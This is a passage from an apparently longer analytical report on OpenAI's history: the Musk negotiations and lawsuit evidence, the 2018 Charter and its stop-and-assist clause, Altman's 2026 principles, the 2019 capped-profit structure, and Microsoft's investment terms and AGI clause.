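- "the true answer is that we want him out", meaning Musk.
- He couldn't imagine converting OpenAI without "a very nasty fight", in which Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

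Brockman and Sutskever also met Musk around this time and, Brockman noted, told him they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there. Musk complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash donations and predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion, but he supported their trying. Afterwards Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it to a B-corp without him, and "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

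Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances" to Musk. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever were still considering Musk's October terms, and that they refused because they felt it would be deceptive to accept and then set up a for-profit without his approval. OpenAI also acknowledged that the two had privately considered removing Musk from the board, and that Sutskever thought this would be morally wrong.

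Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). He described the diary entries as a stream of consciousness, not a straightforward record of what he did or felt, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026). *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that he explained the "morally bankrupt" line by saying he thought converting without Musk would have helped the mission but made it "hard to look at yourself in the mirror".

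The line about a lie mostly helps Brockman, because he was telling himself not to make a commitment he might break. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could suggest that he meant to deceive Musk, but she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.

The word "correctly" is harder to explain. OpenAI says they had told Musk and his key staff that they preferred a B-corp. If so, it is odd that Brockman expected Musk to have a fair complaint about their honesty. He was imagining a future conversion, so the line doesn't prove that he had already lied. But the published notes of what they told Musk about fundraising don't mention that they would still have preferred a for-profit.

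### A digital currency and a merger with Tesla

In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering (ICO), which meant selling newly created digital tokens to raise money. OpenAI says Musk agreed in mid-January that they should try to raise $10 billion this way through a for-profit subsidiary. Zilis later described the idea as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", which may mean that buyers would have paid early for computing time. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about unintended effects. Ten days later Musk refused to support the ICO because he thought it would cause "a massive loss of credibility". Brockman replied that the others had been coming to the same view.

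By then Musk had decided that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote this after seeing a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, which showed 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Brockman objected that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. He also argued that OpenAI's biggest advantage was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they should try their "best to remain a non-profit".

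Gonzalez Rogers cited that phrase among the assurances to Musk. It was a weak assurance, though, because in the same email Brockman told Musk that potential backers had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments". Brockman added that Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

The chart came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired for Tesla in June 2017. Musk wrote at the time, "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me." Karpathy estimated that DeepMind was spending about $500 million a year, not counting computers, while Google's parent company had made a profit of about $20 billion in 2016. He thought OpenAI could not raise money on that scale, and that by publishing its research it might be helping Google for free. He expected that becoming a for-profit would attract investors, but that building a product would distract the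 researchers and the investors might push them in the wrong direction.

Karpathy therefore suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build self-driving cars, and the profits from selling them would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever on 1 February, calling it "exactly right". (Gonzalez Rogers attributed the "cash cow" phrase to Musk, who endorsed it but didn't write it.) According to OpenAI, Musk had been proposing a merger since the autumn and had offered a budget of $1 billion straight away.

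OpenAI's team didn't want to work at Tesla. In September, when discussing whether Tesla might buy Cerebras, Brockman and Sutskever had already pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission. Moving OpenAI into Tesla would have been a bigger break with the charity than creating the B-corp, because Tesla had no legal duty to put humanity first.

### Musk leaves the board

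OpenAI announced on 20 February 2018 that Musk was leaving the board but would continue to donate and advise. OpenAI's stated reason was that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI, so his departure would eliminate a potential future conflict of interest. In its court motion, OpenAI (2025) dated the resignation to 21 February. But on 25 March, Zilis told Musk that he was still technically a director and needed to send Altman a one-line email resigning with effect from 20 February.

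The conflict with Tesla was real and had already begun. Musk had hired Karpathy, and in February he told Zilis that he would "actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla". He wanted her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing.

The announcement also left out Musk's main reason for leaving, which was that he thought OpenAI would fail. In November 2018 he wrote to Gabe Newell, who ran the video game company Valve, that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could find the resources to be an effective counterweight to Google, and had decided to try through Tesla instead. OpenAI's staff probably knew this already, because by OpenAI's account Musk had said much the same at a farewell meeting. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%", and said it would need "billions per year immediately".

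### Who wanted a for-profit

OpenAI argues that it and Musk agreed on a for-profit in 2017 and that the talks failed only because he wanted total control. Musk argues that he insisted throughout that any new entity support the nonprofit's mission, and that his co-founders reassured him while planning something else. The jury in his lawsuit did not decide between these accounts because it found he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

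Both sides rely on notes of a September 2017 call. Musk's lawyers quoted his remark that OpenAI should be an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI published the rest of the sentence, in which he asked how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was philanthropic but also a B-corp or an ordinary company. He added that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form".

The full notes are worse for Musk than his lawyers' version. In the full notes, he described a company that would take over as the main organization, and he later registered one and negotiated for more than half of its shares. That doesn't fit the claim that he would accept only a limited for-profit serving the charity.

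But OpenAI also exaggerates. It says Sutskever, not Musk, suggested connecting the company to the mission, although Musk had called it philanthropic before Sutskever spoke. It also says Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", but the charity now owns about 26% of the company and appoints its directors. Under the 2017 plan, Musk would have appointed most of the first board, and the four founders would have held 84% of the shares. Field's description of the ownership table mentions shares set aside for employees but none for the charity.

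Musk's case is stronger for the period after 20 September. He told Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to leave or to continue as a nonprofit, and all three said they would like to continue. Within seven weeks Brockman and Sutskever had concluded that they really wanted the B-corp, and Altman was willing to help them get it. But Musk soon proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla.

All four founders treated the nonprofit form as negotiable in 2017. Musk registered the company, Brockman wrote the timetable for the change, and Sutskever listed "designing the for-profit structure" among his upcoming tasks in July. Musk said on the September call that he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up. Karnofsky, who was not a founder, reportedly objected to the change.

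The founders also gave little attention to what the charity was owed. A new company would have had to pay the charity a fair price for any technology it took over. In the unredacted parts of the archive's 2017 emails, the founders argued about shares, votes and who would be chief executive, but never mentioned that price.

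## The 2018 Charter

On 2 April 2018, six weeks after OpenAI announced that Musk was leaving its board, Altman sent him a page of principles and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine." OpenAI published the page the following week as its Charter. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that the Charter reflected a strategy it had refined over two years, with feedback from people inside and outside the organization. OpenAI expected the Charter to guide it throughout the development of AGI.

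Brockman had already put some of the main ideas in an email to Musk on 31 January, which the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. He wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He may have believed all of this, but he was also planning how OpenAI should look to others, since he listed these points as ways to keep the "moral high ground" and wrote of a need to "communicate" the outlook.

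Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued for the promise to stop competing with a careful rival, according to a Tech Brew report based on his own notes.

The draft that Musk saw defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative work", but OpenAI deleted the word "creative" before publishing the charter. A program that wrote and designed better than people might have met the draft definition, but to meet the published one it would also have to outperform them at much routine and physical work. The edit probably delays when OpenAI's promises about AGI take effect.

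### What standing it has

The Charter is not part of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation or its bylaws. It gained some contractual force in March 2019, when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company. OpenAI announced that the new company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it cost them their whole financial stake. The company's operating agreement also put the mission and the Charter's principles above any duty to make a profit.

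OpenAI's managers tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter, according to a Next Web article summarizing Karen Hao's 2020 report. The article said the document had taken on a "quasi-religious quality".

It is much less clear that anyone could make OpenAI obey the Charter. The agreements investors signed protected OpenAI from them, because they could hardly complain when the company put the Charter ahead of returns. But the agreements gave the public no grounds to sue if the company ignored it. The Charter claims a fiduciary duty to humanity, and a fiduciary is someone legally bound to put another's interests first. However, the attorneys general, who act for the public, enforce the charity's legal purpose, not statements published on its website.

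The Charter could still matter indirectly in court. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* uses it as evidence of what the certificate means, and *Oberly* seems to leave that use open where the certificate's wording is ambiguous. OpenAI also kept accepting donations after April 2018. If it used the Charter to ask for them, California's rule on the declared purposes of charitable gifts might apply.

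### The four commitments

The founders wrote mostly about "AI" or "digital intelligence" in 2015, but the Charter is mostly about AGI, a technology that did not exist. This change made the mission grander but left OpenAI with fewer duties in the meantime.

**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over how AGI is deployed for everyone's benefit. It said it would not help anyone use AI, including AGI, in ways that hurt humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The duty to benefit everyone therefore covers only AGI, while for other AI OpenAI just has to avoid enabling those harmful uses. It also promised to "diligently act to minimize" conflicts of interest.

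An outsider could check some of this, such as whether directors own shares in the company or its suppliers. But "minimize" allows some conflicts of interest, and people will disagree about when a concentration of power becomes undue. OpenAI's position had changed considerably since 2015. The founders had wanted AI itself to be widely and evenly distributed, but now OpenAI promised only to distribute the benefits. It had also advertised that it didn't need to make money, but in the Charter it said it expected to "marshal substantial resources", which prepared readers for the investors who arrived within a year.

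**Long-term safety.** OpenAI committed to do "the research required to make AGI safe" and to get other developers to adopt it. This was an advance on the 2015 announcement, which named no safety research. But the commitment is nearly impossible to audit, because nobody knows how much research it would take to make AGI safe, and OpenAI named no budget or team. It did not promise a specific share of its computing power for safety until 2023. This part of the Charter also contains the stop-and-assist clause.

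**Technical leadership.** OpenAI claimed that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's impact on society, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anyone can check whether it has stayed near the cutting edge by comparing its models with those of other companies. Of the Charter's commitments, this is the one an ambitious company would have made even without a charitable mission.

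The founders had already wanted a leading laboratory in 2015, but in the charter OpenAI added the argument that it could not do its job without being one. The argument has some merit, because researchers who can't use the most advanced systems can't test their safety methods on them, and governments and rivals may ignore a laboratory that has fallen behind. But each advance by OpenAI also gives its competitors a reason to hurry, and in the same document OpenAI worried about AGI development becoming a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI offered no evidence that the influence it gains by leading outweighs the risk of speeding up its competitors. The stop-and-assist clause addresses such a race only once another project is close to AGI.

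**Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI promised to cooperate actively with research and policy institutions and to provide "public goods" that help society prepare for AGI. In 2018 that included publishing most of its research, but OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce this later. Outsiders can easily see how much OpenAI publishes, but a decline wouldn't show a breach, because OpenAI had announced it in advance. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, however, it also cited competition, which is not one of the Charter's reasons for publishing less. The Charter omits the 2015 promise to share patents with the world.

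### The stop-and-assist clause, word by word

In the Charter, OpenAI considered the possibility that a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" might come "close to building AGI before we do". In that case, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

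It is an unusual thing for any organization to promise, and "commit" is a strong verb. Nearly every other term is loose.

- **"Value-aligned"** has no stated standard. It could mean that the project shares OpenAI's values, or humanity's, or just that its owners intend to spread the benefits. OpenAI would decide, although it has an obvious interest in finding that its rival falls short.
- **"Safety-conscious"** sets a low bar on its face, since a developer can be conscious of safety and still be bad at it. A laboratory could point to its published safety policy, and OpenAI could answer that the policy isn't serious.
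- **"Close to"** is the one term with a number attached, but OpenAI introduced the number with "typical" and "might be", so it is an example and not a rule.
- **"Before we do"** means that a rival which is close to AGI doesn't count if OpenAI is closer.
- **"Stop competing"** could mean closing ChatGPT or only halting work on more advanced models. "Assisting" could mean lending a few researchers or handing over every computer. A "case-by-case agreement" also needs the rival to agree.

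OpenAI did not say who would make the estimate, how often, or whether it would publish the answer.

Anthropic is the natural test case for the clause because it describes itself as a safety company. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that would match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work on a computer by themselves for days. The end of that window was no more than about two years away, and "expect" normally means that something is more likely than not, so the forecast appears to meet the clause's trigger.

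OpenAI could still have said no at several points. Anthropic's "powerful AI" is not quite the Charter's AGI, because a machine could surpass Nobel laureates in biology without being able to do most paid work, much of which is physical. OpenAI has also used other definitions of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could produce about $100 billion in profit. A company's forecast about itself may also be marketing, and OpenAI's directors would have been entitled to use their own estimate.

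Anthropic was also predicting only that powerful AI would exist, not that Anthropic would build it first. Suppose OpenAI's directors had thought there was an 80% chance that somebody would build AGI within two years, and a 40% chance that Anthropic would be first if anybody did. Anthropic's chance would then be 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, well short of even. Even if AGI were certain to arrive within two years, Anthropic would have to be more likely to build it first than everyone else combined to meet the trigger. If three laboratories are level, each has at most a one-in-three chance of being first, so no rival can meet the trigger in the kind of close race the clause was meant to prevent.

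"Success" might instead mean building AGI within two years, even if another project builds it first. On that reading, several rivals could meet the condition at once, and the Charter has no rule for choosing which one OpenAI should help.

### Has the clause already been triggered?

The case that it has starts with Altman's statement in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. If that was right, any laboratory roughly level with OpenAI was close too. Anthropic was plausibly level by April 2026, when its valuation of $800 billion was on a par with OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026). Valuations are weak evidence about research, but investors presumably thought the two had comparable prospects. It is also hard to call Anthropic careless when the man who argued for the clause runs the company. On this argument,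 OpenAI should at least have started talks about how the two companies could stop racing.

Instead, OpenAI kept competing for Anthropic's customers. Desmarais reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its AI for the military without restrictions, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. On 28 February, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War.

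OpenAI's simplest reply is that nobody was about to build AGI before OpenAI, since a rival that was level with it was not ahead. It could also say that the military dispute showed that the two companies had different values, but this argument would be awkward because many people would think Anthropic had been more cautious. A better reply is that the clause works only if there are two competitors. If OpenAI had dropped out in 2025, Google and several Chinese companies would have carried on, and there would have been one fewer competitor that had promised to put humanity first. An agreement between two leading companies not to compete might also have broken antitrust law.

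The last two replies are serious, but they are reasons to think the promise was badly designed. OpenAI did not make the promise conditional on every other company stopping. On the wording alone, OpenAI has probably not broken the clause, mainly because it kept all the important judgments for itself.

OpenAI may also not have been free to keep the promise. In a March 2019 announcement, it restated the promise as a willingness to merge with a "value-aligned organization", even if investors got nothing. Tech Brew reports that preserving the clause was Amodei's top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and that as the deal closed he discovered Microsoft could veto any such merger. The evidence for this is his notes, and he now runs a competitor. If he was right, an investor could block the kind of merger OpenAI had publicly said it was willing to make, though OpenAI could still have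 stopped competing with a rival and lent it researchers without merging.

In April 2025, twelve former employees offered a brief to the court in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that if shareholders controlled OpenAI, it could "no longer credibly commit" to stop competing, because its owners would want it to race ahead and perhaps cut corners on safety, The Decoder reported. One of them, Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to staff about agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing the company. He inferred that Altman was probably misleading them about the Charter too, Fortune (2025) reported. The judge declined to accept the brief, finding that it made factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions before her.

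The former employees were right about the incentives, although even the capped investors of 2019 would have lost a great deal if OpenAI had stepped aside. OpenAI came closest to merging with a rival in November 2023, when its board approached Amodei about combining the company with Anthropic. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the directors hoped to persuade him to replace Altman as chief executive and that the idea did not get far. Her account doesn't connect the approach to any estimate of how close Anthropic was to AGI.

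### Altman's principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* under Altman's name (Altman, 2026). It kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and listed five new principles to guide the work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It did not mention the Charter.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, 2026 |
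|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AGI | 12 | 2, in a text more than twice as long |
| A careful rival close to AGI | OpenAI will stop competing and start assisting | No such promise |
| Working with others on safety | Cooperation with research and policy institutions | "Periods" of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI will act to minimize them | Not mentioned |
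| Conflicts between principles | Not mentioned | OpenAI may "trade off some empowerment for more resilience" |
| Changes to the principles | Not mentioned | OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why |

Altman wrote more about putting AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" than about the moment when someone builds AGI. This emphasis was closer to the founders' language of 2015 than to the Charter. Earlier that month he had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was for nobody to have the ring. Musk had used the same comparison against DeepMind in 2015. AGI was also becoming less important in OpenAI's contracts. On 27 April the company announced that its payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on its technology's progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause in their partnership was no longer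 in force.

The closest substitute for the stop-and-assist promise is Altman's statement that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to ensure it had "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further". This is weaker than a commitment to stop competing, because it is only an expectation and has no trigger. But it allows for OpenAI holding back its own work until it has solved a problem, whoever is ahead, and the Charter contains nothing like that.

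The admission about trade-offs is also useful, because OpenAI's principles had always conflicted in places. For example, it wanted to lead the field but feared a race. Altman used "empowerment" to mean giving users wide freedom and "resilience" to mean society's defences against dangers such as new pathogens. He could imagine restricting people's use of AI if those dangers grew. However, it is harder to hold OpenAI to a principle that it may trade away when circumstances change.

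The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out how well the principles suit OpenAI's business. Altman, for example, attributed the company's enormous purchases of computing power to its belief in universal prosperity. He also offered readers a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and ordinary people holding power, though people who get their AI from one company's service don't control that company. The article noted that he left out the option of many competing providers.

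### Rules for everyone instead of stepping aside

Altman still supported slowing down. Kanchwala reported in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that in September 2026 Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing AI development did not mean stopping it. On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that competition between companies speeds up progress, widens people's choices and makes power harder to concentrate. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

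In the stop-and-assist clause of 2018, OpenAI offered to leave a dangerous race, but it now favoured rules for everyone in the race. Rules could work better, because one laboratory's departure does little if the others continue. But OpenAI has no obligation under such rules until other companies or governments adopt them, whereas it could honour the stop-and-assist clause alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the statement, Downes (2026) called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

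### Whether the Charter still applies

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 16 August 2026, with the stop-and-assist clause intact and no note that another document had replaced it. Willison found that the text had not changed since at least March 2019. The terms on which California and Delaware accepted the 2025 recapitalization also reportedly preserved it. Desmarais took the April post to mean that OpenAI "will no longer step aside" for a safer project, which goes further than anything OpenAI announced.

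Yet OpenAI has been describing itself without the Charter. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that five core principles guided its work, and linked to Altman's post. OpenAI's *Our structure*, in a copy from 6 November 2026, gives the mission and explains the foundation's control of the company but doesn't mention the Charter, which was the company's primary obligation in 2019.

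OpenAI has two sets of principles on its website. The Charter page still describes "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", and neither page explains which set prevails if they conflict. Altman promised in April to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. OpenAI could clarify whether its promise to stop competing is still in force by adding one sentence to the Charter page.

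## The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI was discussing a commercial arm with Microsoft a month before it published the Charter. On 7 March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Nadella and others to ask whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". GeekWire found the email among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. Scott testified in 2026 that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, not Musk. Later in 2018, according to GeekWire, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company and joining the charity's board.

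OpenAI announced OpenAI LP on 11 March 2019. It explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would need to invest billions of dollars. It also wanted to offer employees something like shares in a startup. It knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise enough capital and still serve the mission, so it created one, which it called a "capped-profit" company.

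The offer to employees reversed Altman's 2015 plan to keep researchers' financial upside separate from what they built. From 2019, their stakes were worth more if the company made more money.

### Who ran the company and for whom

In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions, and limited partners take a share of the profits without managing the business. OpenAI LP's general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that the nonprofit owned. The nonprofit's directors controlled the partnership through this company. OpenAI later added another company beneath the partnership, with Microsoft as a minority owner. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains that OpenAI GP LLC managed that company too.

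| Party | Role | Duties and rights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit | Owned the general partner | Its directors owed their duties to the charity and its purpose |
| OpenAI GP LLC | General partner | Ran the partnership for the nonprofit |
| OpenAI LP | Employed most of the staff, about 100 people | Had to put the Charter's aims ahead of profit |
| Investors and employees | Limited partners | Could receive profits up to a ceiling, and accepted that the Charter came first |

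The directors of an ordinary company must oversee the business for the benefit of its shareholders. OpenAI's directors apparently had no such duty to the partnership's investors. The operating agreements were private, but Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, conclude that the directors' only obligation was to carry out the nonprofit's mission.

OpenAI was unusually frank with investors about this. It warned them in a big purple box at the start of their paperwork that the mission came before profit. In the operating agreement of the company Microsoft part-owned, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. OpenAI repeated the warning in the April 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company for stakes in OpenAI, including those held by employees. It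 added there that the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could spend all its cash on research.

The investors had therefore agreed to a maximum return and no minimum, but they were still investing for profit rather than donating. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on $13 billion, as GeekWire reported from the trial.

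### How the cap worked

OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each limited partner in advance. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times what they put in, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invested $10 million, for whom the cap would take effect only after they had made $1 billion.

If the first round totaled $100 million, its investors could receive up to 100 times that, or $10 billion. The table shows how OpenAI would divide the profits due on their stake.

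| Profits due on the stake before the cap | Investors receive | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $11 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |

The $10 billion is the amount the company has to pay out, which is much harder to reach than a $10 billion valuation. If these investors were entitled to half of every payout, with the rest going to employees and other partners, OpenAI would have to distribute $20 billion before the nonprofit received any excess from the round. It would have to earn this money on top of what it spent on computers and salaries and what it chose to reinvest.

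The cap was meant for a company that built AGI and made more money than any business in history. In that case nearly everything would go to the charity, but if OpenAI became only a very successful company, the cap would have no effect. The columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined the nonprofit's board handing investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to benefiting humanity. OpenAI said it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

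OpenAI expected later investors to get lower caps, and Microsoft did. Its $92 billion target was about seven times the $13 billion it had committed, compared with the cap of 100 times in 2019. But because the investments were so much larger, the amount OpenAI had to pay before the nonprofit got the excess had grown enormously. By 2023 OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target in full, as Luciano-Adams reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026).

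The 2023 agreement allotted the nonprofit $6.08 billion of that $275 billion, or about 2.2%, according to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk. Microsoft's share was 15 times larger. This is consistent with the terms Fortune (2023) had reported that January, under which Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would take 49%, other investors another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%.

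The $6.08 billion was 100 times $60.8 million, the value OpenAI put on the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed. The founders did not discuss such a price in their surviving emails from 2017. The $60.8 million was about two-thirds of what the nonprofit had spent from 2016 to 2018. The price may still have been fair, because research can be worth less than it cost, and the nonprofit also kept control and the right to the excess. But Schizer questioned whether Microsoft's contribution was 15 times as important as the nonprofit's.

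OpenAI also loosened the cap. The 2023 article *Non-profit motives* reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. An investor who had put $10 million into the first round and received nothing by then would have returns capped at $1.2 billion after one increase and about $2.07 billion after four. Smith's memo mentioned the same 20% in a footnote.

A ceiling that grows by 20% a year works like a debt with 20% interest. On $275 billion, the first increase would add $55 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025, before any costs, was a little over $20 billion. Unless it could soon pay out more than $55 billion a year, the amount to be paid before the nonprofit received the excess would keep growing, to roughly $570 billion after four increases if OpenAI had paid nothing. Schizer pointed out that the nonprofit would bear the cost of these increases. When asked about the $92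 billion, Nadella answered that Microsoft could just as easily have received nothing. That was a reasonable defence of a high return, but it didn't justify raising the ceiling every year.

In an email of 14 July 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would profit mainly by selling cloud computing. The cap limited what Microsoft could receive as an investor, but not what it could earn as OpenAI's supplier or by selling products built on OpenAI's technology.

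### The safeguards and how they could fail

In March 2019 the nonprofit's board had eight members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked for the partnership, and D'Angelo, Karnofsky, Hoffman, McCauley and Zilis, who did not. OpenAI promised that only a minority of directors would hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, which on a board of eight meant three at most. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, which OpenAI said included decisions about paying investors and employees.

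These rules addressed the most obvious danger, that directors would vote themselves money, and went further than the charity's 2016 bylaws, which required no outside directors. But the limit applied only to stakes in the partnership, and directors can have other reasons to favour investors. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and he was also a director of Microsoft, soon to be the largest. OpenAI counted him among the non-employees and did not explain whether his foundation's stake barred him from any votes. Karnofsky had family ties to Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI.

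The voting rule also depended on somebody recognizing a conflict. That is easy when the decision is about a payout to investors. But launching a product, selling a licence or delaying a model for more safety tests can affect investors just as much, and OpenAI did not say who would decide whether the rule applied to those decisions. The rule would also leave important decisions to very few people if the board shrank.

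Nonprofit control was the most important safeguard, because the directors could use it to refuse a profitable project or replace the chief executive. To use it well, they needed to know what the company was doing, and most of the people who knew now worked for the company and could own part of it. The nonprofit kept some educational programmes and policy work, but Nadella testified that he wasn't aware of it having any full-time employees before March 2026. If it had none, the directors had to rely on the managers they supervised to tell them what the company was doing.

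The safeguards weren't necessarily permanent either. OpenAI wrote in the 2019 announcement that it might update its "implementation as the world changes", but that it was legally and personally committed to the mission.

Campaigners who later defended this structure valued other safeguards besides the cap and the voting rules. In a table of safeguards, Not for Private Gain also listed the leaders' legal duty to the charitable purpose, which the attorneys general could enforce, and the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI the company built. Whether the nonprofit could keep AGI for itself depended on the terms OpenAI agreed with Microsoft.

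### Microsoft's billion

When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, it said it was focusing exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to make a return for investors. Four months later, on 22 July, it announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion. Instead of waiting for AGI, OpenAI now intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019).

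Brockman told Fortune (2019) that this didn't contradict OpenAI's founding philosophy, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology and would use the income to build AGI. He was right that OpenAI had not promised to hand over everything. But a laboratory that needs the income is less free to turn down a sale. In 2020, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

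Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so some of its $1 billion was likely to come back as payment for computing. Scott testified that the two companies had built their first supercomputer together within six months, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it.

The announcement did not mention the approval rights that came with the money. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire read, gave Microsoft a say over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of them by itself. (If its $1 billion was 85% of the total, everyone else had put in less than $200 million.)

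This memo supports Dario Amodei's claim that Microsoft could veto a merger between OpenAI and a safer rival. OpenAI had said in March that it was willing to make such a merger.

The veto didn't give Microsoft control of OpenAI's research or a seat on the nonprofit's board. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deals, testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. That is some evidence that Microsoft didn't abuse the veto, but it doesn't show how much influence the veto gave Microsoft, because OpenAI's managers would have had little reason to ask for something they expected Microsoft to refuse.

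### The clause about AGI

OpenAI licensed only "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft and kept AGI, the most important thing it hoped to build, for itself. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and from then on Microsoft would have no right to the new technology. In principle this was a stronger protection than the cap, because it covered control of the technology as well as the profits from it.

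The exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence had two weaknesses from the start. First, the licence still covered a system just short of AGI, which could be immensely powerful. Second, if the board declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, it would be cutting off the company's main source of money and computers on the basis of a definition that Microsoft could dispute. The phrase "most economically valuable work" was good enough for a statement of principles but would have been hard to apply in a contract worth tens of billions of dollars.

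The companies changed the clause several times before they dropped it.

| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's licence covers only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board decides when OpenAI has reached it |
| 2023 | AGI reportedly means systems able to earn the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts must confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
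| April 2026 | Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technology's progress |

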